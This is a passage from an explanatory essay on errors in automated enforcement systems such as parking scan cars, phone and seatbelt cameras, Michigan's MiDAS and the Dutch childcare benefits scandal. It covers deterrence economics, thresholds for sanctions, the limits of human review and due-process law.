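Appeals can also wrongly uphold a ticket, which appeal statistics then count as correct. George Han received about a dozen of the mistaken bus-lane tickets and at first contested them in court, with little success. The apologies came only after a television station reported the case. In Canberra, courts upheld all 20 of the seatbelt fines that drivers contested, according to WhichCar, even though the faulty legal instrument had put thousands of fines in doubt.

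A random audit samples from all fines, so it can detect wrong ones that drivers never contested. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens considers such sampling the only way to find out how many wrongly fined drivers never object. The sample need not be large. If auditors examined 1,000 randomly chosen fines and found 150 wrong, they could be 95 per cent confident that the true share of wrong fines was between about 13 and 17 per cent.

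Establishing what happened is the harder part. An auditor who looks at the same photograph as the first reviewer will tend to make the same mistakes, so the audit needs other evidence. This could be payment receipts, permit records or the driver's own account, though drivers have an interest in saying they were unloading. Only one municipality in the Dutch survey reported both an internal and an external audit of its scan cars.

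A tester who plants test cases knows the right answer in advance. The tester could park legally with a disabled parking card behind the windscreen and see whether a fine arrived, or park without paying and see whether the system detected it. But this method requires many cases. If 1,000 legally parked test cars produced no fines, the false positive rate could still be as high as 0.3 per cent, because the 95 per cent upper confidence limit after *n* trials without an error is about 3/*n*. At the Dutch base rate, a false positive rate of 0.3 per cent would make a quarter of all fines wrong.

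Planted cases are better than random audits for finding a particular fault. A few test cars in the legal parking zones along New York's M79 bus route would probably have exposed the zones missing from the program before hundreds of drivers received tickets. But testers plant only the situations they have thought of, and someone who remembers to test a parking zone has probably also remembered to put it in the program. Random audits can find faults nobody expected.

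### Missed violations

Much less is known about false negatives, because people don't complain about fines they never received. The Dutch illustration assumes that the scan cars catch every violator. Operators usually delete the cases they would have to recheck to find missed violations, as in Victoria. Dutch municipalities erase the data and photographs as soon as the register shows a valid right to park, and Western Australia permanently deletes every image in which the software finds no suspected offence.

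An enforcer can measure the share of its fines that are wrong, called the false discovery rate, without knowing how many violators escape. If nine fines are right and two are wrong, the rate is 18 per cent whether there were nine violators or 90. But an enforcer can lower the rate by fining only the clearest cases, and without a count of the violators it missed, nobody can tell how many more escape as a result.

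The best evidence on missed violations concerns the police whom the cameras replaced. Until August 2024, New York's bus cameras could enforce only bus-lane rules. The MTA then gained the power to ticket double parking and blocked bus stops, and it issued more than 400,000 such tickets in five months, according to Streetsblog NYC's *ACE In The Hole* (2025). By December 2024 the cameras accounted for 93 per cent of the city's tickets for bus-lane and bus-stop violations. Unless violations rose sharply at the same time, the police had been missing most of them.

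A system can also fail to penalize violations that its cameras have caught. In the leaked Athens data, officers had not yet reviewed 7,500 of the 13,000 flags. Even with better software, any real violations among those 7,500 will go unpunished if officers never review them.

### Who bears the errors

An average false positive rate can hide a much higher rate for a small group. The Dutch disabled parking card is made of paper and belongs to a person, who puts it behind the windscreen of whichever car they are using. By default it is not linked to a number plate, so the register shows no right to park, and an employee looking at photographs may not see the card. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens describes such problems as frequent but gives no count.

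A made-up example shows how unevenly wrongful fines could fall. Of 1,000 legally parked cars, 20 display a disabled parking card. The system wrongly fines two of the 1,000, one with a card and one without. The overall false positive rate is 0.2 per cent, but it is 5 per cent for card holders and 0.1 per cent for everyone else.

Since 2024, card holders have been able to link their card to up to three number plates through an app. This should prevent many of the errors, but the app requires a digital government login, which some card holders cannot manage without help. An estimated 2.5 million people in the Netherlands have poor literacy, and many of them also have limited digital skills. They are more likely to enter the wrong plate in a parking app or misunderstand the objection procedure. If they also object less often, error figures based on objections will be least reliable for the people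 who have the most trouble with the system.

Exposure to wrong fines also varies with where people park. Two of the four largest Dutch cities issue 55 and 80 fines a year per 100 inhabitants, while five smaller cities issue between 5 and about 40. If a tenth of the fines were wrong everywhere, the most heavily fined city would have eight wrong fines a year per 100 inhabitants and the least heavily fined would have 0.5, though some would go to visitors. Within a city, planners use past fines to send scan cars more often to streets where fewer people pay. A driver who always pays but parks in such a street is checked more often, and so is more likely to be wrongly fined even if the false positive rate is the same everywhere. The authority warns that this could lead to indirect discrimination. Suppliers reply that their planning software also sets a minimum frequency of checks for every district.

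The same person can also be wrongly fined repeatedly, because the cause persists until somebody corrects it. One Dutch driver reported a new number plate to the municipality, which failed to store the change properly. The driver then received nine wrong fines and a wheel clamp in a short time.

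## What errors cost and where to set the threshold for a sanction

The driver with nine wrong fines and a wheel clamp lost money and time, and the municipality had to undo its own work. Less obviously, wrong fines also reduce the advantage of obeying the law. Economists have studied enforcement in terms of such incentives since Gary Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1968), which assumes that offenders compare what they gain from an offence with the punishment they can expect. On this view, a €1,000 fine with a one-in-ten chance of being caught deters about as well as a certain fine of €100. Later economists added the possibility that innocent people are fined too.

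### How both kinds of error weaken deterrence

Suppose that breaking a rule brings someone a gain of *g* and that the fine is *S*. As before, *d* is the share of violations the system catches and *f* is the false positive rate. A violator can expect *g* − *dS*. A compliant person can expect −*fS*, since obeying the rule doesn't fully protect anyone from a fine. Breaking the rule therefore pays only if

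*g* > (*d* − *f*) × *S*.

A. Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell set out a condition of this kind in *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law* (2007). Deterrence falls by the same amount whether the system misses one more of every hundred violators, which lowers *d* by 0.01, or fines one more of every hundred innocent people, which raises *f* by 0.01.

| Chance of a fine if guilty | Chance of a fine if innocent | Largest gain that a €200 fine deters |
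|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.2% | €179.60 |
| 80% | 0.2% | €159.60 |
| 90% | 10.2% | €159.60 |
| 50% | 50% | €0 |

In the last row, no fine, however large, would deter anyone, because people are equally likely to be fined whatever they do. Robodebt came close to this for students like Hannah Lowe, because reporting honestly did not protect them.

At realistic error rates, wrongful fines usually weaken deterrence only slightly. Dutch scan cars wrongly fine about 0.2 per cent of compliant cars, which would take 40 cents off the deterrent effect of a €200 fine, even though 15 per cent or more of the fines are wrong. The condition for deterrence includes the false positive rate (the share of compliant cars that are fined) but not the false discovery rate (the share of fines that are wrong). But it assumes that drivers know their chances of being fined. Someone who reads that one fine in six is a mistake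 may greatly overestimate the risk of getting one while parked legally.

An enforcer can make up for the deterrence lost to errors by raising the fine, but innocent people fined by mistake then pay more too. If *d* is 50 per cent and *f* is 10 per cent, deterring everyone who would gain less than €100 from a violation takes a fine of €250. Each check then costs a compliant person €25 on average, and some people will give up a lawful activity to avoid it, which economists call chilling. Ivan Png's *Optimal Subsidies and Damages in the Presence of Judicial Error* (1986) combines damages with a subsidy for the activity, so that court errors don't lead careful people to give it up.

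The alternative is to make fewer mistakes. Kaplow's *The Value of Accuracy in Adjudication* (1994) and Kaplow and Shavell's *Accuracy in the Determination of Liability* (1992) examine what greater accuracy is worth. In the example, if a better check cut *f* from 10 to 2 per cent, a fine of €208 would deter the same people, and a compliant person's expected loss would fall from €25 to about €4. Whether this justifies the cost of the check depends on the case, and Kaplow's *Accuracy in Adjudication* (1998) concludes that the benefits of greater accuracy vary greatly by context.

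### How sure an enforcer should be

Let *q* be the probability that a person is guilty, given the evidence. Let *A* be the cost of sanctioning an innocent person and *B* the cost of letting a guilty one go. Imposing the sanction has an expected error cost of (1 − *q*)*A*, and not imposing it has one of *qB*. The sanction is the cheaper choice when (1 − *q*)*A* is less than *qB*, that is, when

*q* > *A* / (*A* + *B*).

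If punishing an innocent person is as bad as letting a guilty one go, the threshold for a sanction is a 50 per cent probability of guilt, the "more likely than not" standard of civil courts. If it is ten times as bad, the threshold is 91 per cent. Kaplow (2015), in *Information and the Aim of Adjudication*, compares setting the threshold with medicine, where nobody would demand the same probability of benefit for vitamin supplements as for brain surgery.

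Suppose a seatbelt fine is €80. A wrong fine moves that money from the driver to the state, so most of the loss to society comes from the driver's time, the office's work and the unfairness to people who pay without objecting. If these come to €60, and failing to fine an unbelted driver costs €20 in weakened deterrence, the threshold for a fine is a probability of guilt of 60/(60 + 20), or 75 per cent. In the earlier example of 100,000 drivers, 450 of the 649 fines were right, so a flag from the camera meant a 69 per cent probability of guilt. That is below the threshold, so somebody should look at the photograph before the office issues a fine. If a quick, simple refund reduced the cost of a wrong fine to €15, the threshold would fall to 43 per cent and the flag alone would be enough, provided that wrongly fined drivers claimed their refunds.

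The threshold applies to each case, not to the average. Even if 90 per cent of the fines in a batch are correct, most of the people fined in one group, such as drivers in thick grey scarves, may be innocent.

Suppose sensor readings imply a 40 per cent chance that a small metal-plating works is leaking solvent into a river, and the regulator must decide whether to close it for good. A mistaken closure would cost €20 million, because customers would go elsewhere and never return. A real leak would cost €5 million to clean up. The threshold for closure is therefore 20/(20 + 5), or 80 per cent, and the works should stay open. If the river supplied a town's drinking water and a leak would do €180 million of damage, the threshold would be 20/(20 + 180), or 10 per cent, and the regulator should close the works even though it is probably not leaking.

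Those figures are based on a choice between permanent closure and doing nothing. A week's stoppage while inspectors take samples might cost the owner €300,000. If it prevented nearly all the damage from a leak, it would be worthwhile whenever the probability of a leak was above about 6 per cent, even if the damage at stake was only €5 million. A reversible measure is valuable because it lets an enforcer act early on weak evidence, but the stoppage stays reversible only if the sample results come back within the week.

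Kaplow argues that this kind of calculation suits closures better than fines. A closure prevents future harm, so the probability that this particular plant is leaking matters. A fine comes after the act and is useful mainly because people anticipate it. The best threshold for a fine therefore depends on how many more violations a slightly lower standard of proof would deter and how much lawful activity it would discourage, rather than on the probability that the person before the tribunal is guilty.

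The difference matters when compliance improves. As more drivers wear seatbelts, the same blurry photograph becomes less likely to show a real violation. An enforcer following the formula would stop issuing fines based on such photographs, and some drivers might then stop wearing their belts. On Kaplow's analysis, the fall in violations alone does not justify demanding stronger evidence, because the photograph distinguishes belted from unbelted drivers as well as before. The formula is therefore a rough guide for fines, and *B* has to include an effect on behaviour that few enforcers have measured.

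### Penalties set for rare detection

Becker's reasoning explains why legislators might attach a large fine to a small offence. If police officers catch one instance of phone use in 200, a fine of A$1,000 amounts to an expected cost of A$5 each time. If a camera catches one in two, the expected cost rises to A$500, and a fine of A$10 would be enough to bring it back to A$5. Keeping the fine at A$1,000 after installing cameras is therefore far too harsh, unless the expected cost was far too low before.

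An officer's stop ends the offence and warns the driver, whereas a camera fine arrives later by post. A commuter who holds a phone while driving could pass the same camera on ten working days before the first letter comes. At Queensland's rate of A$1,209 an offence, the commuter would owe A$12,090 before having a chance to react to the first fine. Western Australia waived some fines in cases like this, and a legislature could make such relief automatic by treating all offences before the first notice as one.

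Queensland has raised its phone fine, although Becker's reasoning suggests that fines can fall when drivers are more likely to be caught. Smy reports in *Privacy concerns raised over ‘unfair’ AI-assisted mobile phone and seatbelt camera fines* that the fine reached A$1,209 in July 2025, after the state's revenue from traffic fines had tripled to A$464.3 million in a year. If the chance of a fine had also tripled, A$403 would now deter as well as A$1,209 would have before. But the revenue covers all traffic offences, so it doesn't show how much the risk of a phone fine has grown.

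Detection is also far from certain away from the camera sites. Victoria's cameras took 31.4 million photographs in 27 months, which is fewer than three a year for each of the roughly five million registered vehicles. With similar coverage in Queensland, a driver who held a phone on every trip could expect up to three fines a year, or about A$3,600. A driver who did so on one trip in a hundred could expect a fine about once in 35 years. The argument that old penalties have become excessive is therefore strong for habitual offenders and for anyone who regularly passes the same camera, but weak for occasional lapses, so a single fixed amount can't suit both.

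Road deaths in Queensland rose by 9 per cent in 2024, to 302. That might mean that the fines were still too low or that they don't work, but deaths have many causes besides phones, so the figure doesn't settle the question. The state has not made the calculation easy for outsiders. In February 2025 a member of parliament, Michael Berkman, asked for the seatbelt system's false positive and false negative rates and for the justification for "such a substantial fine". The transport minister's reply in Queensland Parliament's *Question on Notice No. 81* (2025) gave neither the rates nor a justification and referred the matter to the treasurer.

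### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The formula can badly underestimate the damage from a wrong demand for money, because the error looks easy to correct with a refund. This happened in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. From about 2005 to 2019, the tax administration wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters or as having no right to their benefit. It had paid the benefit in advance, and it often claimed back a whole year's money over a missing document or a small unpaid contribution. A parent who can't repay €20,000 may fall behind on the rent and borrow elsewhere, and a refund ten years later doesn't undo that.

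From 2013 a risk model scored applications, and officials examined those with high scores. One of its indicators was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. In 2021 Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens fined the tax administration €2.75 million for discriminatory use of nationality data, including in this model. The formula would not have revealed this problem, because it adds up the cost of errors without regard to who bears them. But the model only proposed cases for checking, and much of the harm came from the all-or-nothing recovery of benefits. A more accurate model would not have changed that for the parents it selected.

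By the end of 2025, 69,577 people had applied for redress and the government had recognised 43,753 of them as victims, according to the finance ministry's progress report, *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen* (2026). Each recognised parent receives at least €30,000, and the average is about €40,400. The calculation includes €500 for distress for every half-year the problems lasted, or €8,000 for eight years. Parents can claim further damages, and separate arrangements cover debts, children, former partners and surviving relatives.

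This basic compensation had cost just over €1.7 billion by the end of 2025, according to answers to parliament published by the Dutch senate (Eerste Kamer, 2026). NPO Radio 1's *Staatssecretaris toeslagenaffaire Palmen wil zichzelf overbodig maken* reports that the budget for the whole operation is heading towards €12 billion. That total would be about €274,000 for each recognised parent, nearly seven times the average basic award.

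Redress has also produced errors. A quick first test missed about 14,740 parents whom the full assessment later recognised as victims. In June 2026 the newspaper NRC reported that the ministry had wrongly recognised at least 20,000 parents and paid them €30,000 or more each. NRC relied on internal documents and seven people closely involved in the assessments, according to Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026). If NRC is right, nearly half of all recognitions were mistaken, and some of the rejections in the first test may have been correct.

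Some generosity was defensible. If turning away a real victim is twice as bad as paying someone who wasn't one, the formula favours paying anyone with more than a 33 per cent chance of being a real victim. But senior officials and politicians ignored internal warnings, and the extra cases delayed help for real victims. The formula leaves out this delay because it treats each case separately.

In September 2026, the foundation that handles most claims for further damages was completing about 300 a month, but it needed to complete at least 675 a month to keep the government's end-of-2027 target within reach, according to Dagblad010's *Vertraging dreigt bij toeslagenherstel, Palmen grijpt weer in* (2026). By October the government was expected to miss the target, and each year of delay costs about €200 million, according to Dagblad010's *Geïrriteerde Kamer wil concrete actie sneller toeslagenherstel*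 (2026).

Four in five parents choose that foundation over the ministry's online desk, although the desk can make an offer within a month and the foundation takes three times as long. Some may prefer to tell their story to a person, but distrust of the ministry probably also played a part.

The harm to families is even harder to repair with money. The government had promised to reassess the files of all children removed from victims' homes, but in September 2026 it emerged that it would not do so for now. EenVandaag's *Woede bij ouders en kinderen toeslagenaffaire* (2026) describes one couple whose daughters, aged 12 and 13, had only recently come home from foster care. Removals usually have several causes, so it is hard to say how many the debts caused. In a ruling published on 25 November 2026, a court in The Hague held the state liable for harm to one victim's children. On 3 December,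 Van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti put questions about the ruling to the government in *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag* (2026). If other courts rule the same way, the state's costs will rise again.

### Are rights costs?

An economist could respond to the scandal by assigning a much larger value to *A*. Many philosophers and lawyers would object that this misunderstands what went wrong. A parent falsely branded a fraudster has suffered an injustice, and deterring real fraud does not justify it, even if the benefit outweighs the harm. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin argued in *Principle, Policy, Procedure* (1981) that wrongful punishment inflicts a moral harm beyond the suffering it causes. The objection applies more strongly to Kaplow's analysis of fines, which sets the standard of proof without regard to how likely the accused is to be guilty.

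Economists reply that every system of enforcement punishes some innocent people, and that the only way to avoid all wrongful penalties is to impose none. Kaplow points out that abolishing adjudication would minimise its errors. Anyone who accepts speed cameras has therefore accepted some wrong fines, and refusing to say how many are acceptable doesn't reduce the number. Courts make trade-offs too. American judges, for instance, decide what hearing a person is owed by weighing the risk of error against the burden on the government. Kaplow adds that social welfare can include how legitimate people think the system is, protection against abuse of power, the value of taking part in one's own case and a preference for truth for its own sake.

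The reply works against anyone who demands perfect accuracy, but Dworkin did not demand it. It is less convincing about errors that officials know of and could prevent at little expense. Drivers can accept a small risk of a wrong fine in exchange for safer roads, since they all run the risk and all benefit. Parents singled out partly by nationality were not in that position. A large enough benefit will outweigh *A*, however large *A* is, but a right is supposed to rule out some of those trades altogether.

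The objection is weaker against a temporary stoppage, because a regulator can order one without accusing anyone. It can halt the plating works when it puts the chance of a violation at 10 per cent, take samples, and compensate the owner if the samples are clean. If it fined every plant on the same evidence, it would punish nine innocent owners for each guilty one.

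## What human review catches and misses

Most enforcers deal with weak machine evidence by having a person check it before anyone has to pay a penalty. Defenders of these systems often base their case on that check, since it leaves the final decision to a human. The value of the check depends largely on whether the reviewer has information that the machine lacked.

### Queensland's phone and seatbelt cameras

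In Queensland, software in roadside cameras flags possible phone and seatbelt offences. An employee of the camera supplier looks at each flagged photograph and passes on those that seem to show an offence. Two people at the state's revenue office then check each of those before a fine goes out. The Queensland Audit Office published the numbers for 2024.

| Stage | Cases in 2024 | Share passed to the next stage |
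|---|---|---|
| Assessed by the software | 208.4 million | 1.3% |
| Reviewed by the supplier's staff | 2.7 million | 5% |
| Reviewed by the revenue office | 137,000 | 83% |
| Fined, including fines later withdrawn | 114,000 | |

The supplier's staff rejected about 95 per cent of what the software flagged, and the revenue office rejected 17 per cent of the remainder, so there were roughly 24 flags for every fine. If Queensland had fined drivers for every flag, it could have issued up to 2.7 million fines in a year, in a state of fewer than six million people.

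The software may still be good at its job, which is to discard photographs of drivers who are obviously obeying the law. It cut the reviewers' work by 98.7 per cent. A low threshold flags many innocent drivers to miss few guilty ones, which is sensible if a person looks at every flag. The auditors add that having more flags lets staff check more of the software's assessments while the supplier improves it. But a government that later removed the reviewers to save money would have to raise the threshold first, and the cameras would then miss more offences.

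These counts only record how often people agreed with the software, although the auditors present them as statistics on accuracy. The supplier's staff may have rejected thousands of real offences, but nobody can check because the supplier deletes the images they reject. Their review can remove false positives, but it can't find false negatives because they never see the assessments that the software clears, of which there were more than 205 million in 2024.

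Much less is known about the reviewers' own accuracy. The transport department audits the software every week by comparing its results with human assessments, using the human assessments as the standard. A 2022 privacy review recommended a long-term study of how often the revenue office's final checkers were right. According to the Queensland Department of Transport and Main Roads' *Privacy Impact Assessment* (2024), staff were checking the quality of decisions, but nobody had done the study.

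The auditors mainly criticised the department for not carrying out a full ethical risk assessment, which state policy had required since September 2024. Without one, the department could not know whether it had found all the risks. The Auditor-General, Rachel Vagg, later told a committee that keeping humans in the loop was an important control and that staff needed training for it (Queensland Parliament, *Public Briefing*, 2025). The department planned to adopt the state's risk assessment framework by the end of 2025, according to iTnews' *Qld AI traffic cameras flagged over missing ethical checks*. An assessment might well list reviewer error as a risk, but somebody would still have to measure it.

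Review also intrudes on privacy, because strangers look at photographs taken inside people's cars. The 2024 privacy assessment mentions an internal case in which someone accessed and disclosed camera images without permission. The system's logs were then too weak to monitor staff properly, but the department has since improved them.

### What the picture leaves out

Queensland's revenue office can look up whether a person has a registered exemption from wearing a seatbelt, which a photograph would not show. Without information of this kind, extra reviewers add little. Ruth Keller's scarf misled both the contractor's employee and the police officer. If two reviewers each overlook one wrong flag in ten, and their mistakes are independent, only one in a hundred gets past both. But if one wrong flag in ten comes with a photograph that would mislead anybody, every reviewer will approve it.

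Dutch municipalities differ in how much their reviewers can find out. Nine completed the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens survey on scan cars. In four of them, staff decide every case from an office. In three, staff also work from an office but send an officer to the street when they are unsure. In the other two, an officer always goes to the parked car, and in at least one of them the officer also checks the payment register again.

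The office staff see several photographs and the number plate as the software read it. Many also see the car's history of fines or parking, and the colour and model registered to that plate. This helps them catch misread plates. If the plate belongs to a red Volkswagen and the photograph shows a grey Volvo, the reviewer knows something is wrong. But vehicle records don't show what the driver is doing, such as carrying a washing machine into a nearby house.

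Employers set no time limit, but the authority cites a report by the Amsterdam broadcaster AT5 that reviewers judge dozens of images a minute. At 30 a minute, each image gets two seconds. A case can include several images, so a decision may take longer, but probably not long enough for the reviewer to consider what lies outside the frame.

Sending an officer only in doubtful cases works if the reviewer recognizes when a case is doubtful. A blurred plate or a half-hidden card will raise doubts, but a sharp photograph of an empty car with no payment on record looks like a clear case, so no officer is sent and the driver with the washing machine gets a fine.

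Sending an officer to every flagged car avoids this problem but gives up some of the savings, though it may cost less than it sounds. One supplier says a scan car can check 1,200 vehicles an hour, which would lead to about 13 fines at the average Dutch rate. Officers would make more visits than that, because they would decide not to fine some cars and some drivers would leave before they arrived.

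Reviewers who judge one case at a time can also miss a pattern. The driver whose new number plate the municipality had failed to store got nine wrong fines, each of which could have looked correct on its own. Five of the nine municipalities therefore have automatic limits or alerts. One stops fining after three fines in two weeks and investigates, and another has an employee follow a set procedure from the third fine onwards. One large city allows up to five fines a day, but also has alerts for permit holders who get several. The authority considers a limit of five a day almost no protection, since a driver could get 15 fines in under three days.

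### Michigan's fraud findings

Michigan's unemployment insurance agency let software called MiDAS decide whether people had committed fraud. The system ran from October 2013, and the agency switched off automatic fraud decisions in August 2015. *Cahoo et al v. SAS Analytics Inc. et al*, a 2020 judgment of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, explains how it worked.

MiDAS compared the wages employers reported for each quarter with the weeks in which a person had received benefits. If an employer had not broken the wages down by week, the software spread them evenly over the quarter's 13 weeks, much as Robodebt spread annual income over fortnights. When wages and benefits appeared to overlap, it sent the person a questionnaire asking whether they had intentionally given false information and why they believed they were entitled to benefits.

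Under state law an overpayment is fraud only if the person intended to mislead. MiDAS could not judge intent, so it found fraud if a person failed to return its questionnaire within 10 days online or 14 by post. It also found fraud if they ticked "I needed the money" as their reason, even if they had denied giving false information. The penalty was two to four times the overpayment, with interest of 1 per cent a month, and the agency could take the money from tax refunds and wages. The system went back six years, so many questionnaires went to people who had long since stopped claiming, some at old addresses.

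The agency later reviewed 62,784 fraud findings that nobody had appealed. *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (Michigan Talent Investment Agency, 2017) gives the results.

| How the agency first decided | Cases | Fraud findings reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Computer, then referred to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

The better-known figure of 93 per cent comes from an earlier stage of the review; the figure for the full review is 85 per cent. Associated Press (2017) reported the earlier figure in May, for the first 20,000 or so cases that the computer had handled alone.

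The two groups of cases were not alike, so the difference in their error rates does not show that the investigators cut errors by half. The reviewers overturned every finding based on a failure to reply, and such findings were probably more common among the cases the computer handled alone. In most of the reversed cases, the agency was right that people had received benefits they were not entitled to, but those people had not meant to commit fraud.

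Even so, 44 per cent is a very poor result for cases that had gone to an investigator. One likely reason is that staff deciding fraud cases could use the same decision rules as the software. An employee who treats silence as proof of fraud will make the same mistake as software that does.

It was also hard to tell afterwards whether staff or the system had decided a case. In one case, an employee typed in a claimant's old handwritten answers, and about four hours later the system moved the case from "pending adjudication" to closed. One official testified that she saw no sign of an automated decision, and another swore that she had decided the case herself. The agency estimated that about 15 per cent of all its fraud findings might have been automated, yet its own press release attributes 64 per cent of the reviewed cases to the computer. In May 2017, Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Unemployment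 insurance agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) put the number of cases with some staff involvement at about 28,000, over 5,000 more than the August count of cases referred to investigators. An employee's name in a file is therefore weak evidence that the employee exercised any judgement.

A contractor had recommended the automation partly because staff were reluctant to find fraud, which they saw as too harsh on claimants. That reluctance had probably protected some innocent people. The director switched off the automated decisions after employees warned that the system was finding fraud too often, according to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan in *Cahoo v. FAST Enterprises LLC*. A lawsuit had begun four months earlier, so the warnings may not have been the only reason. An agency lawyer said that his earlier objections to the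 decision rules had been ignored.

The federal Department of Labor told the agency in September 2015 that an automated system may not make fraud determinations. The courts were less decisive. The district judge saw strong evidence that the procedures fell short of due process, but refused to let some 67,000 people sue as a group, partly because the amount of human involvement varied from case to case. On appeal, Sutton (2023) held in *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* that two supervisors were not liable because the remaining claimants had not shown that the procedures broke clearly established law.

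### Do officials defer to machines?

Michigan's investigators may have trusted the software too much, or they may have just followed instructions. Experiments can distinguish between these explanations. In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023), Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc looked for automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. They gave people in the Netherlands a hypothetical decision and a prediction, telling some that the prediction came from an algorithm and others that it came from a human expert.

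In three experiments, with 605 people, 904 people and 1,345 civil servants, participants were no more likely to follow an algorithm's advice than a human expert's. In the second experiment, people followed advice more readily when it matched a stereotype about a group, whether it came from the algorithm or the expert. The civil servants, who took part shortly after the childcare benefits scandal, did not show this pattern. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest the scandal had made the civil servants more alert to discrimination.

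These results offer only limited reassurance about human review. The experiments compared trust in a machine with trust in an expert, so a reviewer who trusted both far too much would appear unbiased. The participants also made only one decision each, whereas a parking reviewer may check a thousand photographs in a day.

In *"Just Like I Thought"* (2023), Friso Selten, Marcel Robeer and Stephan Grimmelikhuijsen tested a mock predictive policing system on Dutch police officers. The officers tended to follow recommendations that agreed with their own professional judgement, and explanations did not increase their trust. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran a larger experiment with 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. The participants were as likely to follow advice from a discriminatory system as from one designed to be fair.

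The most encouraging evidence comes from real decisions at an American child-welfare hotline, where a technical fault had caused a risk tool to display some wrong scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), by Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova, found that staff were less likely to follow the wrong scores than the right ones, even though overriding the tool could require a supervisor's approval. But the staff had also heard the caller and could look up the family's records. A remote parking reviewer has far less information to check the machine's output against.

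### Rules that require a human

Governments often respond to worries about algorithms by requiring human oversight. Ben Green examined 41 such policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) and argued that most people cannot do what these policies ask of them. They follow an algorithm's bad advice, override its good advice and rarely improve the result. The requirement then makes a faulty system look safe enough to adopt and shifts the blame for its mistakes to junior staff.

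Queensland's figures partly counter Green's argument. Reviewers there rejected more than two million flags, and most of the rejections were presumably right, since few drivers break these laws. Green is mainly concerned with harder judgements, though, such as how dangerous a defendant is. Most people can tell a phone from a wallet in a clear photograph, but are much worse at judging from a file whether a stranger meant to deceive, which Michigan needed its staff to do.

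Green would require an agency to justify using the algorithm at all, and to show by experiment that its form of oversight works, before the public approves the system. Airports already test their security staff in a similar way. They insert fictitious images of weapons into the X-ray pictures that staff examine, and count how many are missed. An enforcer could likewise mix photographs of drivers known to be innocent into its reviewers' queue. The test would have to include difficult cases, such as a seat belt hidden under a thick scarf.

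### When the law counts a human step

Under European law, human review can affect whether an automated decision is lawful. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects, as a fine does, or affects them to a similar degree. The article allows exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and laws that contain suitable safeguards.

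Dutch law uses the last exception to let public bodies automate decisions that are not based on profiling, which means using personal data to analyse or predict something about a person. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Advies artikel 22 AVG en geautomatiseerde selectie-instrumenten* (2024) explains the distinction. A computer that selects everyone above a certain amount because a statutory rate applies there is applying the law to a known fact, but it is profiling if it selects the same people because such amounts tend to go with certain risks.

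Article 22 no longer applies once a person is meaningfully involved, so an agency could try to avoid it by adding a reviewer who approves everything. The authority therefore insists that the reviewer must be able to judge whether the machine was right in each case. To do that, the reviewer must know how the automated process works and how it influences the final decision. The agency must also be able to explain this, so that the person affected can defend themselves in court.

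In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on the case of a woman who was refused a loan after the German credit agency SCHUFA gave the lender a score for her. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied the score and that the lender had made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender drew strongly on it. By the same reasoning, a flag from an enforcement system could count as an automated decision if officials nearly always follow it.

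A high approval rate could mean that reviewers are rubber-stamping the machine's decisions or that the machine is very accurate. To tell the difference, a court would need to know what reviewers do when the machine is wrong, and planting known errors among their cases could provide that evidence.

The United Kingdom kept Article 22 when it left the EU but has since replaced it. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 treats a decision as solely automated if no human is meaningfully involved in taking it. For most kinds of data, the Act permits such decisions as long as people are told about them and can comment, contest the outcome and ask for a human to intervene. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity. An enforcer using ordinary data can therefore let a machine decide first and offer a human reviewer to those who object. Only about two in eleven Dutch drivers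 fined with the help of scan cars object to their fines.

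## Notice, hearing and appeal

A right to object helps only people who learn of the penalty in time, understand the reason for it and can afford to contest it. In law, due process means the protections a government owes someone it penalises: notice, reasons, a hearing and an impartial decision. Automation has made penalties much cheaper to impose, but a proper hearing still takes an official's time.

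### Mathews v. Eldridge

American courts use a test from the 1976 Supreme Court case *Mathews v. Eldridge* to decide how much procedure a person is owed. Officials had stopped George Eldridge's disability benefits after reviewing his file, and he argued that they should have given him a hearing first. The Court considered the private interest at stake, the risk of a wrong decision under the existing procedure, how much further safeguards would reduce that risk, and the government's interest, including the cost of extra procedure. It ruled against Eldridge because it expected an earlier hearing to add little to decisions based mainly on medical reports, and because anyone who won a later hearing received the missed payments in full.

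The Court gave no formula, but its reasoning about timing fits into one. Let *L* be what a wrongly penalised person loses before a later hearing can put things right. Let *e* be the amount by which an earlier hearing would lower the chance of a wrong penalty, and *C* what it would cost the public to hold the hearing first. The earlier hearing is worth having if

*e* × *L* > *C*.

Suppose a wrongly fined driver loses €30 in time and trouble before getting a refund. If a hearing before every parking fine prevented ten wrong fines in each hundred, each hearing would be worth €3. If wrongly fined drivers never got their €80 back, each hearing would still be worth only about €11. Any hearing costs more than that, so an objection afterwards is enough, provided that the objection process works.

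Suppose an agency freezes a farmer's livelihood and takes a year to decide the appeal, during which the farmer loses €20,000. A procedure that prevented only three wrong freezes in every hundred cases would be worth €600 per case, enough to pay for a letter and for someone to read the reply. But *C* also includes any harm that continues while the agency waits for the reply. If the farmer spends those weeks felling trees, *C* could be much more than €600.

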